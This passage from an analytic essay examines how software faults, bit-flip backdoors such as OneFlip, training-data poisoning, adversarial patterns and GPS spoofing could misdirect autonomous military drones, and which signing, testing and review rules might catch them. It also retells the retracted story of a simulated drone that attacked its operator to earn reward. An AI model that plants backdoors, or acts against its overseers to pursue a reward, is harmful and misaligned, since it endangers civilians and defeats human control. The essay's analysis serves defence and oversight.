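An altered weight is almost impossible to spot by reading, unlike an altered threshold or "or". In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can control how a network classifies images by changing a single bit (one 0 or 1 in a computer's memory) of a single weight. They called the method OneFlip.

The networks in their experiments store each weight in 32 bits, which the computer divides into a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

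*value* = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

Changing one bit of a weight can have almost no effect or wreck the calculation, depending on the bit's position. If the weight is 0.75, changing the sign bit makes it −0.75, and changing the second bit of the fraction makes it 0.875. Changing the last bit of the exponent doubles it to 1.5, while changing the first bit of the exponent makes it about 2.6 × 10³⁸.

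OneFlip uses the moderate kind of change to insert a backdoor, a hidden alteration that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger is present. It works in the last layer of the network, which scores each category by multiplying many signals by their weights and adding the results. In the researchers' illustration, one of those signals is normally about 0.1. Doubling its weight from 0.75 to 1.5 raises its contribution from 0.075 to 0.15, too little to change the outcome for an ordinary picture. The attacker then computes a faint visual pattern that raises the same signal to 10. When the pattern is present, the signal contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15, which gives that category the highest score, and the network reads a road sign as a 90 km/h limit.

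Earlier methods of this kind mostly started with a pattern and searched for bits that would make the network respond to it, and they needed to alter between ten and a few hundred bits. Li and colleagues instead chose the bit first and then built a pattern to suit it.

Researchers tested OneFlip on four standard image collections, including one of road signs. On average, the altered models classified 99.6 per cent of pictures containing the attacker's pattern as whatever the attacker had chosen. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.06 per cent on average, too little for a user to notice.

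Small devices often run compressed networks, which store their weights as short whole numbers. OneFlip was not built for those, but the same group published an attack that was later in the year. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, report an average success rate of 98.9 per cent, with an average loss of accuracy that rounds to zero. So compression alone would not protect a drone's network.

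The attacker needs a great deal of access: the network's structure and exact weights, some ordinary sample images, and the ability to run a program on the machine that holds the network. That program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that the electrical disturbance alters a bit in a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer. Qiang Zeng, one of the researchers, gave cloud computing as an example in a George Mason University article, because different customers' programs can run on the same hardware there. A drone's computer is not shared with other customers, and an attacker who managed to run a program on it might find it easier to change the threshold than to alter a bit.

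An altered bit in working memory also disappears when the computer loads a fresh copy of the network. If the attacker makes the change in the last stage of training, before the developers save the finished network, it is permanent and every copy contains it.

The group tested image classifiers, not weapons, so the experiments give little evidence of how well a pattern would work on a moving vehicle that a drone sees from 500 metres away through dust. A drone with this backdoor would attack a bus only if somebody had put the pattern on the bus or elsewhere in the camera's view, so one altered bit would not make a whole fleet attack ordinary traffic. An enemy might benefit more from marking its own tanks so that the drones mistook them for buses.

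A cruder alteration needs no pattern. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single altered bit made a whole network malfunction. If the altered bit made one of the network's weights enormous, the effect on a drone would depend partly on luck. If that weight fed the score for "armoured vehicle", the network might class nearly everything as an armoured vehicle, and the rule would permit an attack on the first object in the area. If it fed the score for "bus", the drone would probably attack nothing.

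### Software that follows a wrong instruction

In the cases so far, the software didn't do what people wanted. A weapon can also follow its users' instructions exactly and still attack the wrong people, because the instructions were wrong. Engineers look for wrong changes by comparing the software with an approved version, for instance with a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change. That comparison won't reveal a mistake that was already in the approved version.

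Lavender, a tool that Israeli officers reportedly used in Gaza, is the best-known example. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set the rating at which a person became a potential target. People ordered the strikes, and Lavender did not steer drones or fire weapons.

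One officer told the magazine that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but he said the number changed all the time because "it depends on where you set the bar". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list came to include many police officers and civil defence workers. If his account is right, officers deliberately did what the programmer in the invented example did by accident, and a check of the software would have found no fault.

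The magazine also reported that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. It said the army then approved the system for general use, knowing that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked was a mistake. The exact number of mistakes among the 37,000 people marked can't be calculated from this sample, because officers kept moving the threshold, and a lower threshold normally lets through a larger share of errors. The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation.

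The training data had the same problem. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. Regardless of the threshold, a model trained on such examples will give higher ratings to other civilians with similar phone records. The equivalent for a drone would be training it on pictures of ambulances labelled as military trucks.

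Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that the organisation believes to be Lavender or a closely related one. Training starts with people the army already suspects, and the tool then looks for similar people among those nobody has labelled either way. A book by the unit's commander suggests that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating, but many civilians do both in a war. Without a list of confirmed civilians, it is hard to measure how many civilians the tool marks.

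The army denies most of this. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that its rules required an analyst to examine each target independently. The magazine's sources said this examination often took about 20 seconds and only confirmed that the target was a man.

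The denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the Unit 8200 officer said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". But he was describing a tool the army had used in 2021, and he insisted that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools in the war that followed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems. There is fairly good evidence that a rating with an adjustable threshold existed, but the claims about how low officers set the threshold and how many people died as a result come from anonymous testimony.

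Another often-repeated story about a wrong instruction describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a person giving final permission. According to the organisers' original summary, which Willison (2023) preserved, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission.

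Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation and that Hamilton said he "misspoke" about a thought experiment. PolitiFact quotes his correction, "We've never run that experiment", and reports that he still considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore evidence of one colonel's opinion. The mistake it describes is a real one, since rewarding software for destroying sites without penalizing disobedience is a badly written instruction. But the mistake requires software that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A network that only labels the objects in a picture, while a fixed rule decides what happens next, does not choose actions to earn a reward and cannot plan an attack on its operator.

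### How often small faults misdirect a system

Most small software faults have no noticeable effect, and many of the rest crash the program. A drone whose targeting software crashes will usually attack nothing. If targeting software behaves like other software, an accidental fault would rarely make a drone attack the wrong target.

Records from civilian drones partly support this objection. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, examined bugs that developers had resolved between 2016 and 2019 in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilot programs that fly the aircraft but don't choose targets. After discarding duplicates and vague reports, the researchers had 215 bugs. Logic errors made up 68 per cent, and 90 per cent of those had no symptoms, which leaves only about 15 that did. But the common symptoms included slow drift and mistakes in converting units that sent the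 aircraft to the wrong place while it otherwise flew normally.

Bug counts leave out faults that nobody has found, and a fault that causes no crash is easy to overlook. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the same two programs with AI agents that read the code, proposed possible flaws and tested them in simulated flights. They confirmed 105 previously unreported logic flaws, with effects that included interrupted missions, invalid actions and flights into restricted zones. Flying into a restricted zone is the closest civilian equivalent of a military drone ignoring the limits of its permitted area.

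In one of the flaws, two parts of the program each calculate correctly but use different values for the same height. PX4 can store the height of a waypoint, a point on the route, relative to the drone's home position. In an invented example, home is 200 metres above sea level and the waypoint is 100 metres above home, so the drone heads for 300 metres. During the flight, the operator corrects the height of home to 250 metres. The part of the program that checks for arrival immediately switches to 350 metres, but the part that steers still uses 300. The drone reaches the point and circles there indefinitely because the program never registers that it has arrived.

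Another flaw in PX4 sometimes stops a drone from pausing its mission when the operator orders it to. Two parts of the program share a record of the drone's state, and they don't always update it in sync.

Wrong flight-control settings tend to cause more visible trouble than a wrong confidence threshold. *RouthSearch* (2025) varied the numbers that govern how strongly an autopilot corrects its course. Bad values made simulated drones circle endlessly instead of stopping, fail to hold their position or crash. The autopilot uses those numbers to control the motors many times a second, so a bad value soon affects how the drone flies. A confidence threshold matters only when the software permits or refuses an attack, so a drone with the wrong threshold would show no sign of the fault until then.

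The clearest comparison between accidental and intentional faults comes from self-driving cars. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) put faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Several weeks of random faults turned up none that endangered safety. When they used machine learning to choose the faults and the traffic situations, they found 561 dangerous faults in less than four hours. The objection therefore holds for random faults, at least in those two systems, but not for chosen ones.

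An accidental edit falls somewhere between the two. Unlike random faults, programmers' mistakes tend to occur in the parts of the software they are changing. An army has reason to change the threshold, the target list and the boundaries of the permitted area when it moves its drones to a new front or the enemy repaints its trucks. A mistake in these settings is also unlikely to crash the software, because a threshold of 0.60 is as valid as one of 0.90. A programmer's mistake is therefore more likely to cause a wrong attack than Jha's results for random faults suggest, though nobody can tell how much more likely from studies of cars and autopilots.

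An experiment on real targeting software could estimate how often one small change makes a drone attack the wrong thing. Engineers would make thousands of copies of a working version, each with one small change to a setting, a line of code or a weight. They would run every copy through the same simulated scenes, with realistic numbers of civilians and friendly troops, and sort the results into four groups: no difference, no attack, a missed target and an attack on the wrong thing. If 3,000 randomly chosen changes produced no wrong attacks, the engineers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. An army that made 200 such changes a year could then expect to make a dangerous one less than once every five years, before testing caught any.

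That figure would depend on which changes the engineers chose to test. To choose realistic ones, they would need a log of the edits that programmers and crews really make, including mistakes caught in time, and armies and manufacturers hold those logs. The figure would also apply only to accidents, because someone who searches for a damaging change, as Jha and colleagues did, needs to find only one.

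## Can an attacker make such a change?

An attacker who knows which change would do damage still has to gain access to the drone's computer and then get the drone to accept the altered software. Jha and colleagues could already edit the driving software as they liked, and OneFlip's attacker can run a program on the victim's computer from the start.

An enemy can also mislead a drone without altering its files, by placing a false scene in front of its camera or sending a false signal to its satellite receiver. A false signal affects only the drones within range and ends when the transmitter stops, whereas an altered file stays altered and goes wherever people copy it. The two kinds of attack also need different defences, because even a perfect check on the software can't detect whether the scene in front of the camera is a trick.

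### How a drone can check its own software

The usual protection against altered software is a digital signature. When developers finish a version, a program condenses the whole file into a short number called a fingerprint, often 256 bits long. The developers combine the fingerprint with a secret number, the private key, to make the signature. Every drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. At start-up the drone applies this rule:

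*Run the file only if* the signature matches both the file's fingerprint and the developers' public key.

If someone changes a threshold from 0.90 to 0.60, the file's fingerprint no longer matches the signature, so the drone will not run the file.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly this file, but not that the file is correct. If an intruder alters the software before it is signed, the developers will sign the altered version without knowing it.

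Settings are hard to protect with signatures because crews near the front may need to change the target list or the permitted area several times a week and can't wait for a developer to sign each version. If the designers leave those settings outside the signed file, the values that are easiest to misuse have the least protection. An army can protect them by giving commanders their own signing keys, but then it has many more keys to guard.

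The check also happens only at start-up. It would not notice a bit that changed in working memory an hour later.

### The ways in, from training to capture

An attacker can act before the software exists by poisoning the training data, which means corrupting it so that the finished model misbehaves. Someone who can add pictures or change labels can do this without touching a drone. But they can't set the model's weights directly or be sure what it will learn from the bad pictures. Armies at war also train models on battlefield footage, and the enemy partly controls what appears in it. A digital signature doesn't protect against poisoning, because the developers would unknowingly sign the poisoned model. Developers can protect the model better by recording where each picture came from, having a second person check the labels, and testing the model on pictures that no outside supplier has handled.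 Even those tests will miss a backdoor if none of the pictures contains its trigger.

An attacker could also go through a supplier. A drone maker rarely writes its own camera driver or designs its own computer chip. Many American weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its weaknesses, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). How much harm a bad component can do depends on isolation, which means giving each part of the system access only to what it needs. A camera driver with access to the whole computer could overwrite the confidence threshold. An isolated driver could still send false images, but it couldn't change the threshold.

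Tampering with chips is harder to defend against, because the start-up check itself runs on a chip. A tampered processor could accept any file as genuine. Buyers can take sample chips apart and compare them with the design, but nobody will do that for every $150 guidance module.

An intruder can do the most from inside the developer's own network, because code, settings and weights are stored there before anyone signs them. The company would then sign the altered version and deliver it to customers itself. To prevent this, a developer can keep the private key on a separate device with no network connection, require a second programmer to approve every change, and have another team rebuild the file from the source code to check that the two copies match.

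Most public information about contractors' security concerns leaks. Collins (2026), in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*, reports that the Pentagon agency responsible for inspecting contractors carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. It recorded 815 violations, and 1,032 weaknesses were still open that September. Nearly 60 per cent of the violations involved classified information on an unclassified system. Such a leak does not alter a weapon, but it could help an attacker do so, since an attack like OneFlip requires the network's exact weights.

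After delivery, crews load routes, terrain pictures and updates from a laptop or a memory stick. GAO distinguishes between insiders, who have permission to use a system, and "near-siders", who can physically reach it without permission, like a visitor on a tour of a warship. Remote users have neither permission nor physical access. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders. An altered laptop could pass a bad file to every drone that a unit prepares. Hackers have already attacked servers that supplied Russian drone units with firmware, the stored software that runs a device's basic functions. Signatures work well against bad files if the drone checks each file itself instead of relying on the laptop to check it.

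An attacker who breaks into the data link usually gains an operator's powers, which are more limited than a programmer's. The attacker might send the drone somewhere else or, under last-stage guidance, choose a different target. Changing the model would require something more, such as a drone that accepts updates by radio or a flaw in the receiver's code. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that in fiscal year 2023 "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. A disruption can mean only that something stopped working, so this is stronger evidence that attackers can get in by radio than that they can choose what a weapon hits.

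Encryption keeps an enemy from reading data sent over the link. Authentication checks that each message comes from someone with the right key, so an enemy cannot issue orders. Zeniewski writes in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security* that large military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 generally have strong encryption, whereas most consumer models have only rudimentary security. He adds that even the large drones can be vulnerable through their firmware updates, ground stations or suppliers.

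The last route is capture. Single-use drones often fail to explode, which leaves the enemy with a copy. If the storage is unencrypted, as Ukrainian officials said it was in Zaporizhzhia, the finder can read the target list and spend months testing disguises against the neural network in a laboratory. Capturing one drone doesn't alter the others, but it may expose them, depending on which keys it holds. The public key for checking signatures is harmless if captured, but if every drone uses the same secret radio key, recovering it from one wreck exposes the whole fleet's radio link. Separate keys for each drone and a chip that erases them when somebody opens the case would limit the exposure to one drone.

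### Deceiving software that nobody has changed

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a transmitter that imitates the satellites with slightly wrong timing can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres or more. Most civilian signals carry no proof of where they came from. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate.

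False positions matter for targeting because the rule for attacking includes a geographic boundary. If false satellite signals make a drone calculate its position as 3 kilometres east of where it really is, it will also place everything it sees 3 kilometres too far east. This in effect moves the permitted area 3 kilometres west, perhaps from a trench line onto a village, even though the target list, the threshold and the weights are still as the army approved them. The drone can guard against this by comparing the satellite position with its motion sensors and with stored pictures of the ground. Many drones in Ukraine already navigate by such pictures because of jamming, and false satellite signals have no effect on a drone that ignores satellites.

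An attacker can instead target the camera with printed patterns. Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* describes patterns placed on or near military vehicles that make a detector miss a tank or mistake it for a rock formation or a civilian vehicle. The account is general and includes no experiment. In its examples, the drone fails to recognize a real target. As with OneFlip, a bus would be in danger only if somebody put a pattern on or near it.

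Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested a pattern on flying drones in *FlyTrap* (2025). Their subject was the kind of drone that follows a person and films them. Such a drone can judge distance from the height of the rectangle that its tracker draws around the person, because an object's height in the picture shrinks in proportion to its distance:

*height in the picture* = constant × *real height* ÷ *distance*

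The researchers printed a computed pattern on an umbrella. When the person opened it, the tracker drew too small a rectangle, and the drone flew closer because the person appeared to be farther away. For example, if the rectangle were half as tall as it should be, a drone meant to stay 10 metres away would settle at 5. The team tested the umbrella on a drone whose tracking network they knew and on commercial models from DJI and HoverAir. It brought drones close enough for someone to capture them or make them crash.

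*FlyTrap* shows that a pattern can work outdoors, on a moving aircraft, and on products whose software the researchers had not written. But the drone was already following the person with the umbrella, and the pattern changed how close it came rather than whom it followed. The nearest military equivalent is a targeted soldier or vehicle disrupting the drone's guidance in the final seconds. Redirecting a drone from a tank to a bus would require the tracker's rectangle to move from one to the other, which *FlyTrap* did not test.

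### The cases on record

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been recording video from American Predator drones. American forces had found hours of it on captured laptops. The militants used SkyGrabber, a $26 program sold for downloading films and music from satellite internet broadcasts. It worked because the drones sent their video unencrypted, a weakness American officials had known about since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. Watching the video may have helped the militants avoid the drones. Officials said there was no sign that anyone had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

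Two years later Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone, almost undamaged. Iranian officials said a cyberwarfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his colleagues had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. The drone's good condition fits the Iranian account, though a drone that lost contact and glided down might also survive. Even if the engineer was right, the attack he described deceived the drone's navigation, and the drone carried no weapons.

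The third case concerns a command system rather than a drone. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a battlefield communications network that Anduril, Palantir and other companies are building. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that an internal army memo described "fundamental security" problems in it. Gabriele Chiulli, who wrote the memo, was responsible for authorising the prototype. He wanted the army to treat it as "very high risk" because of the likelihood of an adversary "gaining persistent undetectable access" (The Sunday Guardian). He also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Executive Gov).

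Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of press reports, says that any authorised user could access all the data and that the system kept no log of what users did. The missing log may be the worse flaw, because a log would at least let the army find out afterwards who had changed a target's coordinates.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the army says it has since mitigated several of the risks. Chiulli wrote the memo on 5 September 2025 about a prototype, and a developer ought to find such gaps at that stage. But soldiers also used the prototype outside the laboratory. By the end of that month, Anduril was advertising a live-fire exercise in Colorado in which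 soldiers using NGC2 had fired 26 missions with howitzers. The memo describes an opening for attackers but doesn't report that anyone used it.

NGC2 does suggest an attack that signatures on a drone can't prevent. An intruder in a command network could change the coordinates or permitted area that commanders send to a weapon without touching its software. The order would still arrive encrypted and from the right sender, but it could direct the weapon to the wrong village.

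No public case shows an enemy altering the targeting logic of a weapon. Wilson and Donnelly describe a hypothetical case in which a state subtly changes the weights or confidence limits of an enemy's drone swarm, causing it to attack civilian infrastructure. The lack of public cases is some evidence that this is hard to do, or that attackers with that much access prefer to steal secrets or shut systems down. This evidence is not strong, because armed drones that choose their own targets are new and few, and an army that fell victim might mistake the attack for a malfunction and would have good reason to keep quiet if it didn't.

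### What testers found in American weapons

American tests show that operators can easily miss an intrusion. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed reports of cyber tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. In one test, the testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and its operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. In another, the intrusion-detection software worked correctly, but its warning light was always red and people had stopped looking at it. One test team went unnoticed for several weeks.

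Testers often broke into weapon systems easily. Two testers needed an hour to enter one system and a day to control it fully. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon official objected that such timings mean little, since a real enemy could spend months on an attack. Several teams managed to copy, change or delete data, and one took over the operators' screens. Nearly every major programme that went through these tests had weaknesses serious enough to threaten its mission. Programmes didn't always fix the weaknesses reported to them, and one had fixed only 1 of the 20 that an earlier test had identified.

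Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers received information about the design that an enemy wouldn't have. The test organisations answered that an enemy has far more time. One test team had only 41 hours with the system. In at least one other case, testers weren't allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon depended on it. That is a serious omission for altered targeting software, because an intruder can do the most on the developer's network.

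These results are old, and the weapons were still in development, so the makers may have repaired many faults before delivery. GAO also does not report that any team changed what a weapon would attack. The findings support only the claim that people with modest tools could get into expensive American weapons and alter data there.

Newer figures are a little better. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face in combat. The test office found that 6 could, 4 could not and 2 could in part, and it attributed the failures mainly to cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. Even if they were a random sample, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent, and they weren't random because the office tests different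 weapons each year.

The same report lists networks and subsystems that remained off-limits to cyber testers. It also recommends cyber assessments of "software factories", the organisations and tools that build military software, and of their supply chains. A signature offers a drone the least protection at this stage, while its software is being built and supplied.

Fewer people are now available to do this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which summarises a later GAO report. Hegseth called the posts he cut redundant. Staff told GAO that they had lost expertise in fields such as electronic warfare. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, partly because entries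 on the list were merged, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

GAO's most recent findings, from 28 September 2026, concern business software such as accounting systems. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* reports that 3 of 18 programmes had no approved cybersecurity strategy. This figure should not be applied to weapons.

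### Does removing the radio close the way in?

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range at Karlskoga in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone belonged to a BAE Systems Bofors programme, and its AI came from the Uppsala company Scaleout Systems. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that no human took part in the selection or the strike, and that a drone that can do this without a communications link is essentially immune to jamming.

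The drone's link stayed up throughout the test, and a pilot stood by but never had to step in. People had set the mission and its limits beforehand. The demonstration is good evidence that a small aircraft can carry software that finds, ranks and attacks a target, at least on a prepared range with few objects in view. It provides little evidence of how the drone would behave alone. BAE's own account of the event doesn't mention the strike.

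Scharre objects that cutting a drone's link doesn't stop malicious software from getting in on the ground. This would also apply to the drone if it had no radio, because it would still receive its model, code and mission before take-off. Removing the radio closes only the route into the software that normally gives an attacker the least power over how the drone recognises targets. The ranking also gives an attacker something new to alter, since swapping the values of two categories would send the drone to a different object.

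Autonomy therefore keeps out only attackers who use radio during the flight. An army that removes the radio from its drones should spend more on checking what it loads onto them.

### What AI has changed for attackers

Breaking into a developer's network used to take a skilled team. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The institute had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so, and stronger models have been released since.

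American commanders take the prospect seriously. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the defence of the Pentagon's networks, told a conference in September 2026 that the ways an enemy could use AI agents were "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity". *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) also reports his warning that the Pentagon had put off maintaining those networks for decades.

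A simulated office network is very different from a weapon. Nobody was defending the institute's network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Company networks also run familiar products that appear thousands of times in a model's training data. A drone's computer may have no internet connection and run code that has never been public, so an attacker would first need a copy of the code to study.

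The attacker's goal is also harder to reach than control of a network, where a model can check whether it has succeeded. Someone who wants a drone to attack buses has to make a change that survives signing, passes the army's tests and has the intended effect in a place the attacker can't observe. A model could help with parts of this. AI agents have already found flaws in two open-source autopilot programs, as Liang and colleagues showed, and a captured drone with unencrypted storage would give them similar material.

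AI has probably made it easier to break into a developer's network, but as far as published work shows, it has helped attackers much less with the steps that follow. Defenders can use the same AI models to find their own weaknesses first, though a workshop that sells $150 guidance modules may be less able to do this than a large contractor with a security team.

### What would settle the question

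An army could test this on its own drones by asking an independent team to make one harmless change, such as altering a confidence threshold, on a drone with no warhead. The team would then have to get the drone to start up and fly with the change in place. It would have months instead of days, and permission to attack the developer's network, the suppliers and the maintenance laptops as well as the aircraft. For each route, the army would record how far the team got, how long it took, which defence stopped it and whether anyone noticed.

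If the test team succeeded even once, that would prove an attacker can make such a change to that drone. If the team failed on every route, a more skilled or patient one might still succeed, but the test would give a minimum for the effort required. Repeating the test with newer AI models would show how fast that minimum was falling.

To investigate a real attack in which a drone hit the wrong target, investigators could compare the fingerprint of the software it was running with that of the version the army approved. If the two differ, somebody changed the file after approval. If they match, the change came before approval or happened only in memory, the drone was deceived, or the approved software was wrong from the start. The comparison is possible only if the drone transmits the software's fingerprint to its base before launch, because the explosion usually destroys the computer.

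## Would military testing and review catch it?

Signatures and fingerprints can't reveal a fault that was already in the software when the army approved it. Testers have to find it, and they will look only if the army's rules require testing of the altered software.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. The 2012 version listed software coding errors, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version keeps all three, so American policy has covered both mistakes and enemy interference since at least 2012.

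The US Department of Defense directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. It also makes the Pentagon's head of research responsible for overseeing minimum standards of reliability.

Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, including cyberattacks, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. This also applies to last-stage guidance, which the directive classes as semi-autonomous. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask the operator for more input, and without a data link it can only break off.

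The rules on later software changes matter most for small faults. In 2012 the US Department of Defense required a regression test after any change, to confirm that critical safety features still worked. The 2023 version drops the term "regression test". Testers must now use the best methods the department has available, with automated tools and simulation whenever feasible. This lets them adopt better methods, but it also removes a named test that an outsider could ask to see.

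The 2023 text also adds the words "as directed by the DOT&E" to the sentence about later changes. This could mean that the test office only directs what data to collect, or that it also decides which changes need testing. Deciding that would be hard for an office that lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

Autonomous weapons need further approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but fast reprogramming can also introduce mistakes quickly.

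Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again targeting only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

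Most of the drones in Ukraine would fall into the first group if they were American. The Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably fall into the second when it fires automatically. Weapons exempt from senior review can therefore be dangerous, though the testing rules still apply to them.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause expressly kept the legal review. The 2023 clause doesn't, but another paragraph still requires legal reviews. Neither clause lets the deputy secretary waive testing. The Pentagon must now tell Congress about every waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

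### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No updated text has come to light, so the 2023 version is the latest that the public can read.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. In April it approved a revised targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Congress may learn of an update before the public does, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

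The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and keep them controllable. It requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That rule would forbid a supplier's unannounced software update, but it would not stop a faulty one that the government had approved.

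Opinions about the revision differ. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that Senator Ruben Gallego feared the Pentagon would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, the former official who was tasked with updating the directive in 2022, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The Senate's defence bill, as it stood that month, would have written some of the directive's testing rules into law and required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Such reports would give Congress some evidence of how often approved weapons fail.

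### When does a small change count as a new system?

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, its intended missions, surroundings or targets, or the expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The difference must be large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon.

Some tiny edits clearly meet that test. If a programmer deletes the one line that makes a drone wait for an operator to choose a target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The directive requires a senior review when a modification makes a weapon autonomous for the first time, unless an exemption applies. Adding buses to the target list would probably also require a new review, because it changes the intended targets.

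Military testing and review probably would not catch a confidence threshold lowered from 0.90 to 0.60. The drone's mission, area and target list stay the same, and its commander still intends to attack armoured vehicles. In the invented example, though, that edit raised the chance that an attack was wrong from about 6 to about 51 per cent. A review that depends largely on what people intend will catch a deliberate change of purpose, but it is likely to miss a mistake that changes what the weapon does without changing anyone's intentions.

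The testing rules cover "any further changes", so they should catch the lower threshold, but they let testers decide how much testing is appropriate. The rules single out new or revised "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking, and the Congressional Research Service reads this to include changes caused by machine learning. A lower threshold makes the drone pass from searching to attacking more often but adds no new state, so a tester who is looking for new states might approve it after a light check.

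A small software change might also escape review under international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, but it doesn't define "new". The Red Cross advises states to repeat the review when a modification alters a weapon's function, but a state could argue that a drone with a lower threshold has the same function and just performs it less well. The United States never ratified the protocol, though Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon modifies an autonomous weapon.

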